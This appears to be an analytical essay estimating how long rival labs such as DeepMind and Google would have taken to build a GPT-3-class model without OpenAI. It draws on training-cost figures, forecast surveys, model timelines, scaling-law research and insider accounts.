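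Some labs could also have built larger language models sooner if they had thought it worthwhile. Epoch AI finds that the largest language models caught up with the largest AI models of other kinds only around mid-2020. Until then, some labs were putting more compute into other problems than anyone had put into a language model.

### The falling price of a GPT-3

Cottier estimates that the final training run for GPT-3 cost about $12 million, with a 90% interval of $5 million to $33 million. He estimates that compute for the whole project, including preliminary experiments and failed attempts, cost about $49 million, a ninth of DeepMind's total spending in 2017.

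Few organisations outside industry could have paid that much. Besiroglu and colleagues found that, among the quarter of notable models that used the most compute for their time, the share produced by academic labs fell from about 65% in the early 2010s to about 10% in the early 2020s. Teams entirely from industry produced 81% in 2022. The largest language-style model from an academically led team used less than 1% of the compute of the largest from industry, even though the team could use a US national laboratory's supercomputers.

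The price then fell quickly. In 2022 Meta trained OPT-175B, a deliberate copy of GPT-3, and Cottier puts the cost of its final run at $1.7 million, a seventh of the cost of GPT-3's. Most of the saving came from doing the same arithmetic in fewer hours of chip time. OpenAI had used Nvidia's V100 chip, which can perform at most 125 trillion operations a second, and Meta used the A100, which can perform 312 trillion and rented for about the same price. Meta also kept its chips busier. It reported getting 47% of their maximum speed, against 21% for OpenAI. For a run of 3.1 × 10^23 FLOP, the chip time needed is

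- V100: 3.1 × 10^23 / (0.21 × 1.25 × 10^14) ≈ 1.2 × 10^10 seconds, or 3.3 million hours
- A100: 3.1 × 10^23 / (0.47 × 3.12 × 10^14) ≈ 2.1 × 10^9 seconds, or 0.6 million hours

Nvidia developed the faster chip independently of GPT-3. It announced the A100 in May 2020, the same month OpenAI published the GPT-3 paper, and must have designed it well before. It is less clear that utilisation would have improved without GPT-3, because engineers got better at running very large jobs partly by trying to build models like it. Even if Meta had achieved only OpenAI's 21% utilisation, the newer chip would have cut the cost to around $5 million.

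As the price of compute fell, companies also spent more on it. The cost of the most compute-intensive training runs has multiplied by about 2.4 each year since 2016, according to Fattorini, Maslej and colleagues (2024), with a 90% interval of 2.0 to 2.9. Epoch AI puts the growth at 3.5 times a year, in figures updated in November 2026. These rates include the rush to build language models after ChatGPT, so they overstate how fast budgets would have grown if nobody had released it.

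A more cautious calculation assumes that budgets don't grow at all and asks when a GPT-3 would have become cheap enough. Epoch AI finds that chip performance per dollar has improved by 49% a year since 2023. Better training methods reduce the cost too, because a newer model needs less compute to reach the same performance. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) collects three estimates of this effect, which put the time for the compute requirement to halve at between six and eight months. This is roughly a threefold saving each year. Starting from $12 million in May 2020, these rates give the following dates:

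| Most a developer will pay for the final run | Affordable with better chips only | Affordable with better chips and training methods |
|---|---|---|
| $12 million | 2020 | 2020 |
| $3 million | 2023 | 2021 |
| $1 million | 2026 | 2022 |
| $100,000 | 2032 | 2023 |

Meta's $1.7 million run in 2022 falls between the two columns, as expected, because Meta gained from better engineering but closely copied OpenAI's model design. The right-hand column is probably too optimistic for a world without GPT-3, because much of the research that made training more efficient came from labs already trying to build large language models, and fewer labs would have been doing that.

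Still, the table shows that price alone would have delayed a GPT-3-class model until 2026 only if every developer had refused to spend more than $1 million on a run and training methods had not improved for six years. Even the first assumption is implausible, because Google trained Meena with a third of GPT-3's compute, which would have cost about $4 million at OpenAI's prices. The expense is now trivial for a large company. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* counts more than 30 models trained at the scale of GPT-4, which used at least 30 times as much compute as GPT-3.

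### What researchers expected

The surveys give much later dates. In May and June 2016, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues asked researchers who had published at two leading machine learning conferences when AI would be able to do 32 specific tasks, and 352 replied (*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, 2017). OpenAI was then about six months old and had not yet turned to large language models, so the answers are close to a forecast for a world in which OpenAI was never founded.

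The survey defined a task as feasible if one of the best-resourced labs could do it within a year, whether or not any lab would choose to. Half the respondents estimated the year by which a task had a 50% chance of being feasible, and the rest estimated the chance that it would be feasible within a fixed number of years. Grace and colleagues combined the two sets of answers.

Scott Alexander, in *Through a Glass Darkly*, an essay written after ChatGPT came out, compared the forecasts with what had happened, using judges to decide when AI had first done each task. Five of the tasks resemble things that people now ask of a chatbot:

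| Task | Answers when asked for a year | Both kinds of answer combined | Judged achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer simple factual questions using the internet | 2021 | 2023 | 2022 |
| Answer open-ended factual questions using the internet | 2026 | 2026 | 2022 |
| Answer questions that have no definite answer | 2026 | 2026 | 2022 |
| Write simple Python code | 2026 | 2024 | 2021 |
| Write a good high-school history essay | 2023 | 2026 | 2023 |

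AI did these things one to four years earlier than the combined forecasts, and three years earlier on average. That matches the lower end of the estimate of three to seven years, but the comparison makes the estimate look better supported than it is. The table contains only tasks that the judges considered done by early 2023, which makes progress look faster than it was. The same researchers expected AI to translate as well as an amateur and to handle telephone banking by 2024, and neither had happened when Alexander wrote. In 2016 the researchers also did not know about the transformer, which Google published a year later, so only part of any unexpected progress was due to OpenAI.

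Levermore (2023) scored the researchers' forecasts for all 32 tasks and judged that 10 had become feasible. The researchers had expected about 9, so they weren't pessimistic about AI in general. Their Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the probability they gave and what happened, was 0.21. Zero is perfect, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. Making all their predicted timelines 1.5 times longer or shorter would have made the score worse. AI had advanced faster than they expected at writing text and code, and more slowly at games and robotics. One possible explanation is that labs moved money and people from games and robots to language, as OpenAI did, but language may also have been easier than it looked.

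A later survey, *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022), collected answers much closer to GPT-3's release, in September and October 2019, and gave some respondents a corrected version in March 2020. It asked when AI would have done something publicly, which suits the arrival of ChatGPT better than asking when a lab could do it. The respondents had noticed some progress in language. Researchers surveyed in 2016 had expected an AI to write a *New York Times* bestseller by 2059, while the new group said 2034.

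However, they did not expect anything like ChatGPT within three years. Those who were asked for a year gave a median of ten years, or about 2029, for a ten-page college history essay that would earn a high grade. They gave the same median for simple Python code, which the judges in Alexander's comparison said was achieved in 2021. By these forecasts, OpenAI's work and everything else that happened after 2019 brought some abilities forward by most of a decade.

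But the answers changed with the wording. Researchers asked for the chance of a good college essay within five years gave a median of 50%, which implies 2024 instead of 2029. The two questions are logically equivalent, and fewer than 20 people answered each. This five-year difference is larger than most of the delays anyone would want to measure with these forecasts.

Grace's repeat of the 2016 survey in summer 2022 gave even less reason to trust such forecasts. The researchers could already read about GPT-3 and InstructGPT, yet they expected five of the milestones to take between four and ten years. ChatGPT came out about three months after the survey closed, and Alexander's judges ruled that it had met those five for the first time. Anyone relying on the researchers' answers would have expected a ChatGPT-like system years too late.

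Alexander suspects that many respondents pick a distance that sounds right for a hard but possible task, whatever the year. Between 2016 and 2022, the typical forecast moved three years further into the future. If he is right, "ten years" in 2019 meant that a task seemed difficult, and was not an estimate of when Google or anyone else would have managed it.

The surveys are better evidence that few machine learning researchers expected ChatGPT than of how long a similar system would have taken without OpenAI. About 80% of the respondents to both the 2016 and 2019 surveys worked in universities, but the delay would have depended much more on the few people at large companies who could approve a training run costing tens of millions of dollars.

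## How soon other labs trained models like GPT-3

Few people could approve a training run as expensive as GPT-3's, and few of them left forecasts, but we know what their companies built. DeepMind had a better model within seven months of the GPT-3 paper, and at least half a dozen other developers had trained models of similar scale by the spring of 2022. All of them could read OpenAI's papers first, so these dates are only indirect evidence of how long they would have taken without OpenAI.

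### The models and their dates

The table gives compute in units of 10^23 FLOP, so Cottier's threshold for a GPT-3-class model is 1.

| Model | Developer | Trained | Published | Parameters | Compute (10^23 FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Megatron-LM | Nvidia | by Sept 2019 | Sept 2019 | 8.3 billion | 0.08 |
| T5 | Google | by Oct 2019 | Oct 2019 | 11 billion | 0.4 |
| Meena | Google | by Jan 2020 | Jan 2020 | 2.6 billion | 1.1 |
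| Turing-NLG | Microsoft | by Feb 2020 | Feb 2020 | 17 billion | 0.2 |
| **GPT-3** | OpenAI | about Oct 2019 | May 2020 | 175 billion | 3.1 |
| Gopher | DeepMind | Nov–Dec 2020 | Dec 2021 | 280 billion | 5.5 |
| Jurassic-1 | AI21 Labs | by Aug 2021 | Aug 2021 | 178 billion | 3.2 |
| HyperCLOVA | Naver | by Sept 2021 | Sept 2021 | 82 billion | up to 2.8 |
| LaMDA (base model) | Google | by Sept 2021 | Jan 2022 | 137 billion | 5.5 |
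| Megatron-Turing NLG | Microsoft and Nvidia | by Oct 2021 | Jan 2022 | 530 billion | 8.6 |
| PaLM | Google | by Apr 2022 | Apr 2022 | 540 billion | 25 |
| OPT-175B | Meta | around the end of 2021 | May 2022 | 175 billion | 3.1 |
| BLOOM | BigScience | Mar–July 2022 | July 2022 | 176 billion | 3.9 |

The compute figures for Gopher, LaMDA and PaLM come from *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022). DeepMind's own figure for Gopher is slightly higher, at 6.3, because it includes operations that the chips repeated to save memory. Most of the other figures are six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. The HyperCLOVA figure assumes that the model was trained on all 560 billion tokens of Naver's corpus, described in *What Changes Can Large-scale Language Models Bring?* (2021), so it may be too high. The T5 figure is an estimate from electricity use. *Carbon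 Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* (2021) reports that training took 86 megawatt-hours for T5 and 232 for Meena on the same type of chip, which suggests that T5 used a little over a third of Meena's compute.

Google's *GShard* (June 2020) describes a translation model with 600 billion parameters, more than three times as many as GPT-3. The model was sparse, meaning that it used only a small part of its parameters for each token. Training it took about a tenth as much electricity as training Meena, so Google probably used less than a twentieth as much compute as GPT-3 took. Although the paper came out a month after the GPT-3 paper, Google must have started the work before it could read about GPT-3. It was already scaling up its models, but in a way that didn't lead directly to a general language model.

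Nvidia also had most of the machinery for a GPT-3 in 2019. Shoeybi, Patwary and colleagues (2019), in *Megatron-LM*, trained their largest model on 512 V100 chips, which together sustained 15.1 × 10^15 operations a second. The model read about 157 billion tokens, which at that speed takes about a week. On the same chips GPT-3 would have taken

3.1 × 10^23 / (15.1 × 10^15) ≈ 2.1 × 10^7 seconds, or eight months

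Four times as many chips would have cut this to two months if they had worked equally efficiently. They probably would not have, because Nvidia split each copy of its model over eight chips, and a model 21 times larger needs many more. Still, this was an engineering problem of a kind Nvidia was good at. The company had also seen results improve steadily up to 8.3 billion parameters. (Its model followed the design of GPT-2, so even the rows above GPT-3 in the table owe something to OpenAI.)

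### Seven months or two years

*Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, Rethink Priorities' summary of Cottier's case studies, reports that another lab had produced a better model than GPT-3 seven months after GPT-3 became public. After 23 months, a lab openly shared a model about as good as GPT-3 for the first time. That model was also the first successful attempt to copy GPT-3 deliberately.

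The seven months run from when OpenAI published GPT-3 to December 2020, when DeepMind finished training Gopher (Rae, Borgeaud et al., 2021, *Scaling Language Models*). DeepMind trained Gopher for 920 hours (38 days), partly on web pages it had collected only that November. Gopher beat earlier language models on about 81% of the tasks where they could be compared, and there is little doubt that it was better than GPT-3. But the seven months understate how far DeepMind was behind, because OpenAI had finished training GPT-3 before it published. If OpenAI finished training in October 2019, as Cottier guesses, DeepMind was 14 months behind.

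Meta's OPT-175B marks the end of the 23 months. In *OPT*, Zhang, Roller and colleagues (2022) set out to roughly match GPT-3 and described the result as comparable. Cottier accepted it as equally good because its average accuracy over 14 tests was about 2% lower, just within his limit. In January 2023 he added a correction saying that OPT-175B and BLOOM, which an international research collaboration had released in July 2022, were both very likely significantly less capable than GPT-3. Meta's results already contained a hint of this. On ten tasks, OPT-175B roughly matched GPT-3 when it was given no examples, but did worse on average when it was given some. Learning from examples in the input was the ability that had made GPT-3 stand out.

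With the correction, nobody had openly replicated GPT-3 by the time ChatGPT came out. Two weeks before the launch, Cottier was 90% confident that no model that anyone could download was clearly better than GPT-3. GLM-130B, which Tsinghua University and the start-up Zhipu had announced in August 2022, came close, but users needed approval to download it. Meta's LLaMA models, which beat GPT-3 on most standard tests, followed in February 2023. Measured to LLaMA's release, the lag is 33 months instead of 23.

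The long lag matters less for when a ChatGPT-like system would arrive, because that depends on the fastest capable company, not on anyone giving a model away. But the seven-month lag is for Gopher, which outsiders could not use. DeepMind stated in Gopher's documentation that it would not make the model public. The first rival to sell access to a model of this size was probably AI21 Labs, an Israeli start-up, which offered Jurassic-1 to customers in August 2021, nearly 15 months after the GPT-3 paper.

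Deliberate copying took a long time even though OpenAI had published its method. Cottier found that the main obstacle for most developers was a lack of compute, followed by a lack of experienced engineers. EleutherAI, a group made up largely of volunteers, tried to replicate GPT-3 but only reached a model with 20 billion parameters, trained with a sixth of GPT-3's compute. Meta had enough money but still struggled. Zhang, Roller and colleagues at Meta restarted their run by hand at least 35 times in two months because of hardware failures, and replaced more than 100 machines. They also had to lower the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the model, when the loss shot up.

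Without OpenAI, DeepMind and Google were the two labs most likely to have trained a model like GPT-3 first. They had the compute, the data and the engineers. According to Cottier, they lacked the insight that such models were useful and that the benefits of scaling were predictable. A paper can give that insight to every lab at once.

### Why copying is quicker than discovering

*Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez et al., 2022) argues that scaling laws "de-risk" investment, because a company can spend a known amount for a fairly predictable improvement. GPT-3 reduced the risk further by showing other labs that a hundredfold increase in size was worth paying for.

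Suppose a lab needs b months to build a model once it has committed to the project. After reading about GPT-3 it takes r months to commit, and without GPT-3 it would have committed s months after May 2020. Then

observed lag = min(s, r) + b

delay without GPT-3 = s + b

If b is 5 and r is 2, we observe a lag of seven months, whether the lab would have committed after two months anyway or would otherwise have waited two years. The delay would have been seven months in the first case and 29 months in the second. If the lab had started before GPT-3 appeared, s is negative and the lag equals the delay.

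In this simple model, the lag is a lower bound on the delay, except for any lab that GPT-3 slowed down. The model also assumes that b stays the same, but OpenAI's papers almost certainly reduced it.

Many later developers copied details of OpenAI's models. Naver called HyperCLOVA a Korean variant of GPT-3. Meta largely reused GPT-3's settings, partly to reduce the risk of unstable training. The team planning BLOOM ran its experiments with GPT-2's architecture and GPT-3's settings, as it explains in *What Language Model to Train if You Have One Million GPU Hours?* (2022).

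They also copied OpenAI's mistake of training large models on too little text. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on 300 billion tokens, and DeepMind, AI21 Labs and Meta all used the same number for models of the same size or larger. In 2022 DeepMind found that such models were much too big for the amount of text they were trained on. Its Chinchilla model had a quarter of Gopher's parameters and was trained on more than four times as many tokens. It used about the same compute as Gopher and performed better. If the labs had worked out the best design independently, they probably would not all have made the same mistake. They could have taken it from the scaling-laws paper instead of GPT-3, but OpenAI published that paper too.

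The timing also suggests imitation. Ganguli and colleagues plotted public announcements of dense (not sparse) language models with at least 100 billion parameters, and found a spike about a year after GPT-3. It takes roughly a year to notice a result, get a budget and train a model. If the labs had been working independently, their announcements would have been more spread out, and one or two might have come before GPT-3 in May 2020. The arrival of Nvidia's A100 chip in 2020 could also explain the spike, but not Gopher, which DeepMind trained on an older generation of Google's chips.

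Microsoft and Nvidia are an intermediate case. Each had held the record for model size before GPT-3, and by October 2021 they had jointly built Megatron-Turing NLG, which has 530 billion parameters. *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B* (Smith, Patwary and colleagues, 2022) describes it as the largest dense transformer language model to date. Both companies had been building larger models since 2019 and would presumably have continued without GPT-3. But their records had grown from 8.3 billion parameters to 17 billion in about five months, and a jump from 17 billion to 530 billion looks more like a response to GPT-3 than a continuation. At their earlier pace, they would have reached GPT-3's 175 billion parameters in the second half of 2021. This estimate extrapolates from only two models, so it deserves little weight.

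Cottier did not think other labs had been about to make the same discovery. His best guess was that without OpenAI's papers, it would have taken six months (90% interval 1 to 18) before anyone else either discovered the scaling laws or trained a model as capable as GPT-3. Six months seems too short for training the model, because other labs took at least seven months even after reading about GPT-3. It is more plausible for discovering the scaling laws, which needed only small experiments.

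A better estimate of when DeepMind would have trained a model like GPT-3 without knowing about GPT-3 is Gopher's actual date plus six months, since Cottier thinks that knowledge sped DeepMind up by about that much. This gives June 2021, 13 months after the GPT-3 paper, and his interval for the speed-up gives a range from January 2021 to June 2022. DeepMind would still have had GPT-2 and the scaling-laws paper to learn from. The resulting model would have been a base model that DeepMind did not intend to release.

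### Scaling research outside OpenAI

In December 2017, before OpenAI published its scaling-laws paper, Hestness, Narang and colleagues at the Chinese company Baidu reported that larger models improve predictably. Ganguli and colleagues, several of whom also wrote the OpenAI paper, credit the Baidu team with noticing this first. For *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, the team trained models for translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition on larger and larger portions of a dataset, and searched for the best model size at each step. In every case the error fell as a power of the amount of data. Better network designs lowered the error at every dataset size but did not make it fall faster as the data grew.

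For models that predict the next word, the loss was proportional to D^(−0.066), where D is the amount of text. Doubling the text reduced the loss by about 4.5%. To halve the loss, one would need

2^(1/0.066) ≈ 36,000

times as much text, and a model about 1,400 times larger, given the team's finding that the best model size grew as D^0.69. A manager at Baidu could reasonably have taken this as an argument against a huge language model. OpenAI's curves were about as shallow. The difference was that OpenAI had seen what GPT-2 could do and bet that a modest fall in loss would bring large gains in ability. The Baidu team treated language models mainly as components of systems for translation and speech recognition.

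The study was also much smaller in scale than GPT-3, and its language models used an older design than the transformer. Its largest text sample was several hundred times smaller than GPT-3's training text. All the experiments together would have taken about 50 years on a single chip, while GPT-3's final training run would have taken roughly 375 years on a single, faster chip. The longest run lasted six weeks, and the team often ran out of memory. The team did suggest using the curves to work out how much compute a given accuracy would require, which a company would want to know before spending millions on one model.

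This research had some connection to OpenAI's. The earlier results that Hestness and colleagues cite include a Baidu speech recognition system whose errors fell as a power of the amount of training data. Dario Amodei, the first author of that work, joined OpenAI in 2016 and was later a senior author of both the scaling-laws paper and the GPT-3 paper.

Rosenfeld, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2019), in *A Constructive Prediction of the Generalization Error Across Scales*, came closer to a planning tool. Working mostly at universities, they put model size and data into one formula. Leaving out a correction for very small models, it is

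error ≈ a/n^α + b/m^β + c

where n is the amount of data, m is the number of parameters, and c is the error that remains however large both become. The other letters are constants fitted to the results of small models. On a collection of Wikipedia articles, such a fit predicted the loss of larger models with an average error of 0.5%. On a standard set of images, they used only models up to a sixteenth of the full size and samples up to an eighth of the data, and the average error was 4.5%.

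Their largest language model had 41 million parameters, and GPT-3 has over 4,000 times as many. Nobody could have known in 2019 whether the formula would hold that far. OpenAI extrapolated by a factor of about 120, from 1.5 billion parameters to 175 billion. It first published a successful prediction over a much larger range with GPT-4, using models trained with as little as a ten-thousandth of the final compute. *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) attributes this success to infrastructure built for the purpose.

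The formula could have been more useful than OpenAI's advice. If α and β are about equal, increasing data and parameters in the same proportion reduces the error with the least compute. DeepMind arrived at a similar rule in 2022, using a formula of the same form. Cottier estimates that following DeepMind's rule would have cut the compute for a model as good as GPT-3 by a factor of three, to about 10^23 FLOP, which is roughly what Google used to train Meena. So a lab that followed Rosenfeld's approach might have matched GPT-3 without using a record amount of compute, though it would have had to trust a formula fitted to very small models.

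Other researchers read this work. Google's *GShard* cites the Baidu study and a 2019 follow-up by some of the same people. Yet 29 months passed between the Baidu study and the GPT-3 paper, and nobody outside OpenAI used the curves to justify a language model anywhere near GPT-3's size. Transformers were new and chips were slower for much of that time, so it's unfair to count all 29 months as hesitation. But the gap weakens the idea that another lab would have scaled up as soon as someone published the curves.

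### How quickly rivals matched later advances

Rivals have caught up with some of OpenAI's later advances much faster:

| OpenAI's advance | First comparable model from a rival | Lag | First comparable model to download | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, May 2020 | Gopher, Dec 2020 (private) | 7 months | LLaMA, Feb 2023 | 33 months |
| DALL-E 2 (images), Apr 2022 | Google's Imagen, May 2022 (private) | under 2 months | Stable Diffusion, Aug 2022 | 4 months |
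| GPT-4, Mar 2023 | Google's Gemini Ultra, Dec 2023 | 9 months | Llama 3.1 405B, July 2024 | 16 months |
| o1-preview (reasoning), Sept 2024 | DeepSeek's R1-Lite-Preview, Nov 2024 | 2 months | DeepSeek-R1, Jan 2025 | 4 months |

The last row is the most striking because rivals took longer to match GPT-3 than o1, even though OpenAI had disclosed far more about GPT-3. OpenAI trained o1 to work through a problem at length before answering, but did not publish the method and hid most of the model's reasoning from users. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, still matched o1 within months and published its own method.

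The lags differ partly because the advances require different things. A reasoning model needs a strong base model, which several labs had by 2024, and comparatively little extra training. Stable Diffusion used about a sixth of GPT-3's compute. GPT-3 and GPT-4 each required a much larger base model than most rivals had trained, and their lags are longer. The delay in scaling is therefore better compared with GPT-4's lag than with o1's. Some lags are also short because other labs had already started the work. DeepSeek published the reinforcement learning method behind its reasoning models in February 2024, seven months before o1-preview.

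The field was also far more crowded by 2024, when many more companies had large clusters of chips, experienced staff and a chatbot business to defend. Adding labs shortens the expected wait for the first success even if no individual lab gets faster. Suppose each lab has a rate of 0.2 a year, so that it would take five years on average by itself. The expected wait is then 1/0.6 years, or 20 months, with three labs, and 1/3 of a year, or four months, with fifteen. A large share of the companies in the field in 2024 had entered it because of ChatGPT, so a lag of two to four months from that year is very weak evidence of how long the few labs of 2020 would have taken without OpenAI.

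## Whether other labs believed in scaling

Google and DeepMind, which Google has owned since 2014, could have afforded a model like GPT-3 before OpenAI built one. Gwern noted in 2020 that GPT-3 took only about twice as much compute as AlphaGo Zero, the Go-playing program that DeepMind described in 2017. How long the two labs would have taken without OpenAI therefore depends largely on whether they wanted to spend that much on a language model. Few internal documents about this are public, so the evidence is mostly what people have said. Some spoke in 2020, and others years later, when they had reputations or lawsuits to consider.

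### The case that rivals lacked conviction

In July 2020, Andy Jones argued in *Are We in an AI Overhang?* that companies could already build far more powerful systems than GPT-3. He expected that within months GPT-3 would trigger projects a hundred times larger at Google and Facebook. A reader asked why Google, which had invented the transformer, hadn't already trained such a model in private.

Gwern replied that Google had no such model because its researchers, unlike OpenAI's, did not believe in the scaling hypothesis. This hypothesis says that once a network has a suitable design, just making it bigger and training it on more data will produce more and more general intelligence. Google had two main AI labs at the time, and Gwern thought they had different reasons for holding back.

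Google Brain was too practical to build huge models without an expected use. It would build something like GShard, a huge sparse translation model, because it could expect to use it in Google Translate. DeepMind wanted to build general intelligence, but expected to assemble it from parts modelled on the brain, such as long-term memory and exploration, and to invent an algorithm for each. It was willing to scale up a method once it worked on a hard problem, as it did with Go. Gwern called this view the "weak scaling hypothesis" and guessed that DeepMind's plan would take another decade or two.

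OpenAI had fewer people than DeepMind and no parent company to fund it, so it couldn't have won by DeepMind's methods and had less to lose by trying something else. Gwern thinks rivals could copy OpenAI's approach fairly easily but lacked "the courage of their convictions".

It was reasonable, however, to doubt that scaling would continue. Gwern, an enthusiast for scaling, had looked at the results of Meena, Megatron-LM, T5 and Turing-NLG and thought that the gains from size were starting to shrink, so that going beyond about 100 billion parameters might be hard to justify. Researchers at Google, Nvidia and Microsoft had the same results, and a manager who read them as Gwern did could sensibly have refused to pay for a model ten times larger than any before it.

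### Replies from 2020

Some readers thought Gwern was underrating Google. One pointed out that Google Brain had built T5, which was roughly eight times larger than GPT-2, only about half a year after GPT-2, and had concluded that size was a key to progress. (The actual figures were closer to seven times and eight months.) This reader would not have been surprised by a trillion-parameter model from Google by the end of 2020. Google did announce a model that large in January 2021, but it was sparse, like GShard.

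Another commenter argued that companies didn't need to believe in the scaling hypothesis to keep scaling. Nvidia had trained its 8.3-billion-parameter model almost as an afterthought, and Microsoft seemed to have built Turing-NLG mainly to test its training software. Larger models worked better and hardware was getting cheaper, so a company could approve a few million dollars for a better product without having a theory of intelligence. In the commenter's view, OpenAI's belief in scaling let it make in one jump the progress that other companies would have made gradually over a series of papers. The commenter put the difference at "a handful of years" at most.

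Gwern did not dispute that figure, but thought a handful of years was enough to decide who would get there first. The figure is one of the few guesses about the delay made before anyone knew how quickly rivals would follow GPT-3, and it overlaps with the later estimate of three to seven years. But it was a passing phrase in an online argument, and neither side had calculated it.

Gwern's general rule was that people attempt this kind of research only when their resources multiplied by their fanaticism exceeds some threshold. Many companies could have afforded to train large image-recognition networks years before 2012, but the breakthrough, AlexNet, came from a graduate student using two gaming graphics cards. By then, a computer capable of the training cost perhaps $1,500.

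The rule implies that a less convinced lab has to wait for lower prices. Suppose a lab would have spent only a tenth of the $12 million that GPT-3's final run cost. If chips improved by 49% a year and nothing else changed, it would have had to wait

ln(10) / ln(1.49) ≈ 5.8 years

If better training methods also cut the cost threefold each year, the wait would be about 18 months. Both rates come from the earlier estimates of falling costs, and the threefold rate depends on other labs doing the research. So if other labs believed in scaling much less than OpenAI did, the delay could be several years, but only if progress in training methods also nearly stopped.

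The difference may not have been so large. Another commenter asked whether Google might be right for the next five years, because better performance might not repay its cost. Someone replied that there was at least a 30% chance of this, but that a 70% chance of being first with a trillion-dollar technology would easily justify spending a billion dollars. The same reasoning applies to smaller sums. GPT-3's final run cost less than 3% of what DeepMind spent in 2017, so DeepMind could have thought scaling would probably fail and still considered it worth trying. No other lab tried it, which suggests that either they gave it a very low chance of working or nobody with a budget had weighed the odds and the payoff against the cost.

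### What the labs did next

On 26 October 2020, Gwern observed that no model had come near GPT-3 in the 152 days since its paper. No other dense model had even passed Turing-NLG's 17 billion parameters. The following month DeepMind began training Gopher, which was larger than GPT-3, but outsiders didn't learn about it for another year. Gwern's observation was correct as far as published papers showed, but it was a poor basis for predicting what DeepMind would do next.

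Gwern had also predicted that few organisations would change their research philosophy because of GPT-3. But by mid-2022, Gwern wrote in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* that DeepMind and Google Brain were prioritising scaling. Gwern thought DeepMind had changed fairly quickly and Google Brain perhaps more slowly, even though its leader, Jeff Dean, was enthusiastic about large models. This counts against the idea that the labs were too set in their ways to change. But they changed after seeing GPT-3, so it doesn't show that they would have scaled without it.

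People who had expected other companies to rush into building much larger models were also wrong. Nine months after his post, Jones called it "shrill". He still thought companies could run far larger projects, but persuading the people with the money had been much harder than he had expected. PaLM, which Google published in April 2022, used about eight times as much compute as GPT-3, and nobody had repeated OpenAI's hundredfold increase in size. This fits the commenter's view that companies scale in steps. If they did so even after GPT-3 had shown that a jump could work, it's hard to believe that one of them was about to make such a jump in 2020.

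### What insiders told Cottier

Cottier put the question to people who had worked on large language models. Geoffrey Irving's answer is the most valuable because he was at DeepMind at the time. He said his colleagues had started scaling up language models before GPT-3 because they wanted models that could communicate with people, for research on alignment, which means getting AI systems to do what people intend. In some of the schemes they had in mind, AI systems would help people judge the work of other AI systems.

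So DeepMind had a reason to build large language models even if it didn't believe that scale alone would lead to general intelligence. Gwern's account leaves this out. But a safety team may be content with a model that is good enough for its experiments. Irving's remark that GPT-3 "did add an organizational push" suggests that the project needed wider support to reach Gopher's size, though he didn't say how long it would otherwise have taken. Irving had also spent two years on this research at OpenAI before joining DeepMind, experience he would not have had if OpenAI had never been founded.

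Iulia Turc, a former software engineer at Google Research who had worked with models such as BERT, told Cottier that somebody else would inevitably have reached GPT-3's scale, but declined to guess when. Turc said Google clearly had the resources even before OpenAI did, but "it's unclear to me whether it would have been a priority". When Cottier asked whether GPT-3's size and abilities had surprised leading researchers, Turc said they had been impressive as engineering but not surprising.

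The third person, who had trained large models at an AI safety lab, said about a year, the same figure Cottier used in his trend calculation. Other groups had been training larger models every few months and getting better results, but not everyone had realised that scale was the main reason for the improvement.

All three answers are compatible. People at Google and DeepMind were building larger language models in 2019, and they could have built one as large as GPT-3, but doing so wasn't yet a priority for either organisation.

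GPT-3 may have changed other labs' views on scaling gradually. OpenAI deliberately wrote a dull paper and published it in May 2020 without its usual blog post. Google searches for GPT-3 stayed at 1–2% of their eventual peak until 11 July, then reached the peak later that month, after people with early access began posting demonstrations. These included working code, which would have been hard to ignore even for a manager who had ignored the paper.

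### From 11 months to six

To estimate how much GPT-3 had sped up DeepMind and Google, Cottier lowered his 11-month figure to six, because Turc had not found GPT-3 very surprising and because the trend did not fully reflect the growing interest in language models at the top labs since GPT and BERT in 2018. He also widened the 90% interval from 5–17 months to 1–18, because he knew almost nothing about the two labs' plans in early 2020. He made these changes by judgment.

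The safety-lab researcher's answer counts twice, once in the 11 months and again among the interviews. This hardly matters. Without it, the starting figure would be

(0.3 × 25 + 0.5 × 2) / 0.8 ≈ 10.6 months

A bigger problem is that Cottier gives one figure for two labs in different positions. DeepMind had a project under way, so GPT-3 may have saved it only a few months. Google Brain might have waited much longer to prioritize a dense model of that size. Google Brain's priorities affect the delay only if DeepMind would have been slow.

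The interval also leaves little room for the possibility that GPT-3's push was decisive. Suppose there was a 60% chance that DeepMind's project would have reached the same size six months later without GPT-3, and a 40% chance that it would have stayed small for another two years. (These numbers are made up.) The average speed-up is then

0.6 × 6 + 0.4 × 24 ≈ 13 months

The median is still six months, as in Cottier's estimate, but the average is more than a year. The probability of the slower case depends on what DeepMind's leaders thought of language models.

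### DeepMind's doubts about language

Demis Hassabis, who co-founded and runs DeepMind, doubted for years that a machine could learn much about the world from text. Mallaby (2026), in *The Infinity Machine*, a biography of Hassabis, traces this view to the company's founding in 2010. DeepMind's business plan called the idea "that language is intelligence expressed" mistaken but highly influential, according to a chapter that UX Magazine has republished. The plan is unusually good evidence because Hassabis approved it long before anyone could know how language models would turn out.

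Hassabis had two reasons for doubt, which he explained to Mallaby after ChatGPT came out. One was the grounding problem. An AI system of the 1990s might store the fact that a dog has legs, but couldn't connect the word "legs" with the legs in a picture. Hassabis thought that a machine would have to act in the world, or in a simulation like a game, to learn what words refer to. He now thinks that language carries more of this knowledge than he realised, partly because the people who give feedback to language models have experienced the world themselves.

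The other reason was the variety of human behaviour. Hassabis would have guessed that describing it all might take something like 10^50 bits of information, far more than anyone has ever written down. But the roughly 14 trillion words on the internet seem to capture most of it. He said he would have expected a model trained on all those words to be "pathetic".

A smaller experiment might not have removed these doubts. Someone who believes that text leaves out most of what matters could accept that a language model's loss falls smoothly with size and still expect even a large model to understand very little. So the scaling-laws paper alone might not have persuaded Hassabis to pay for a GPT-3. Mallaby also reports that Hassabis and his colleagues disparaged OpenAI's work as brute force without intelligence.

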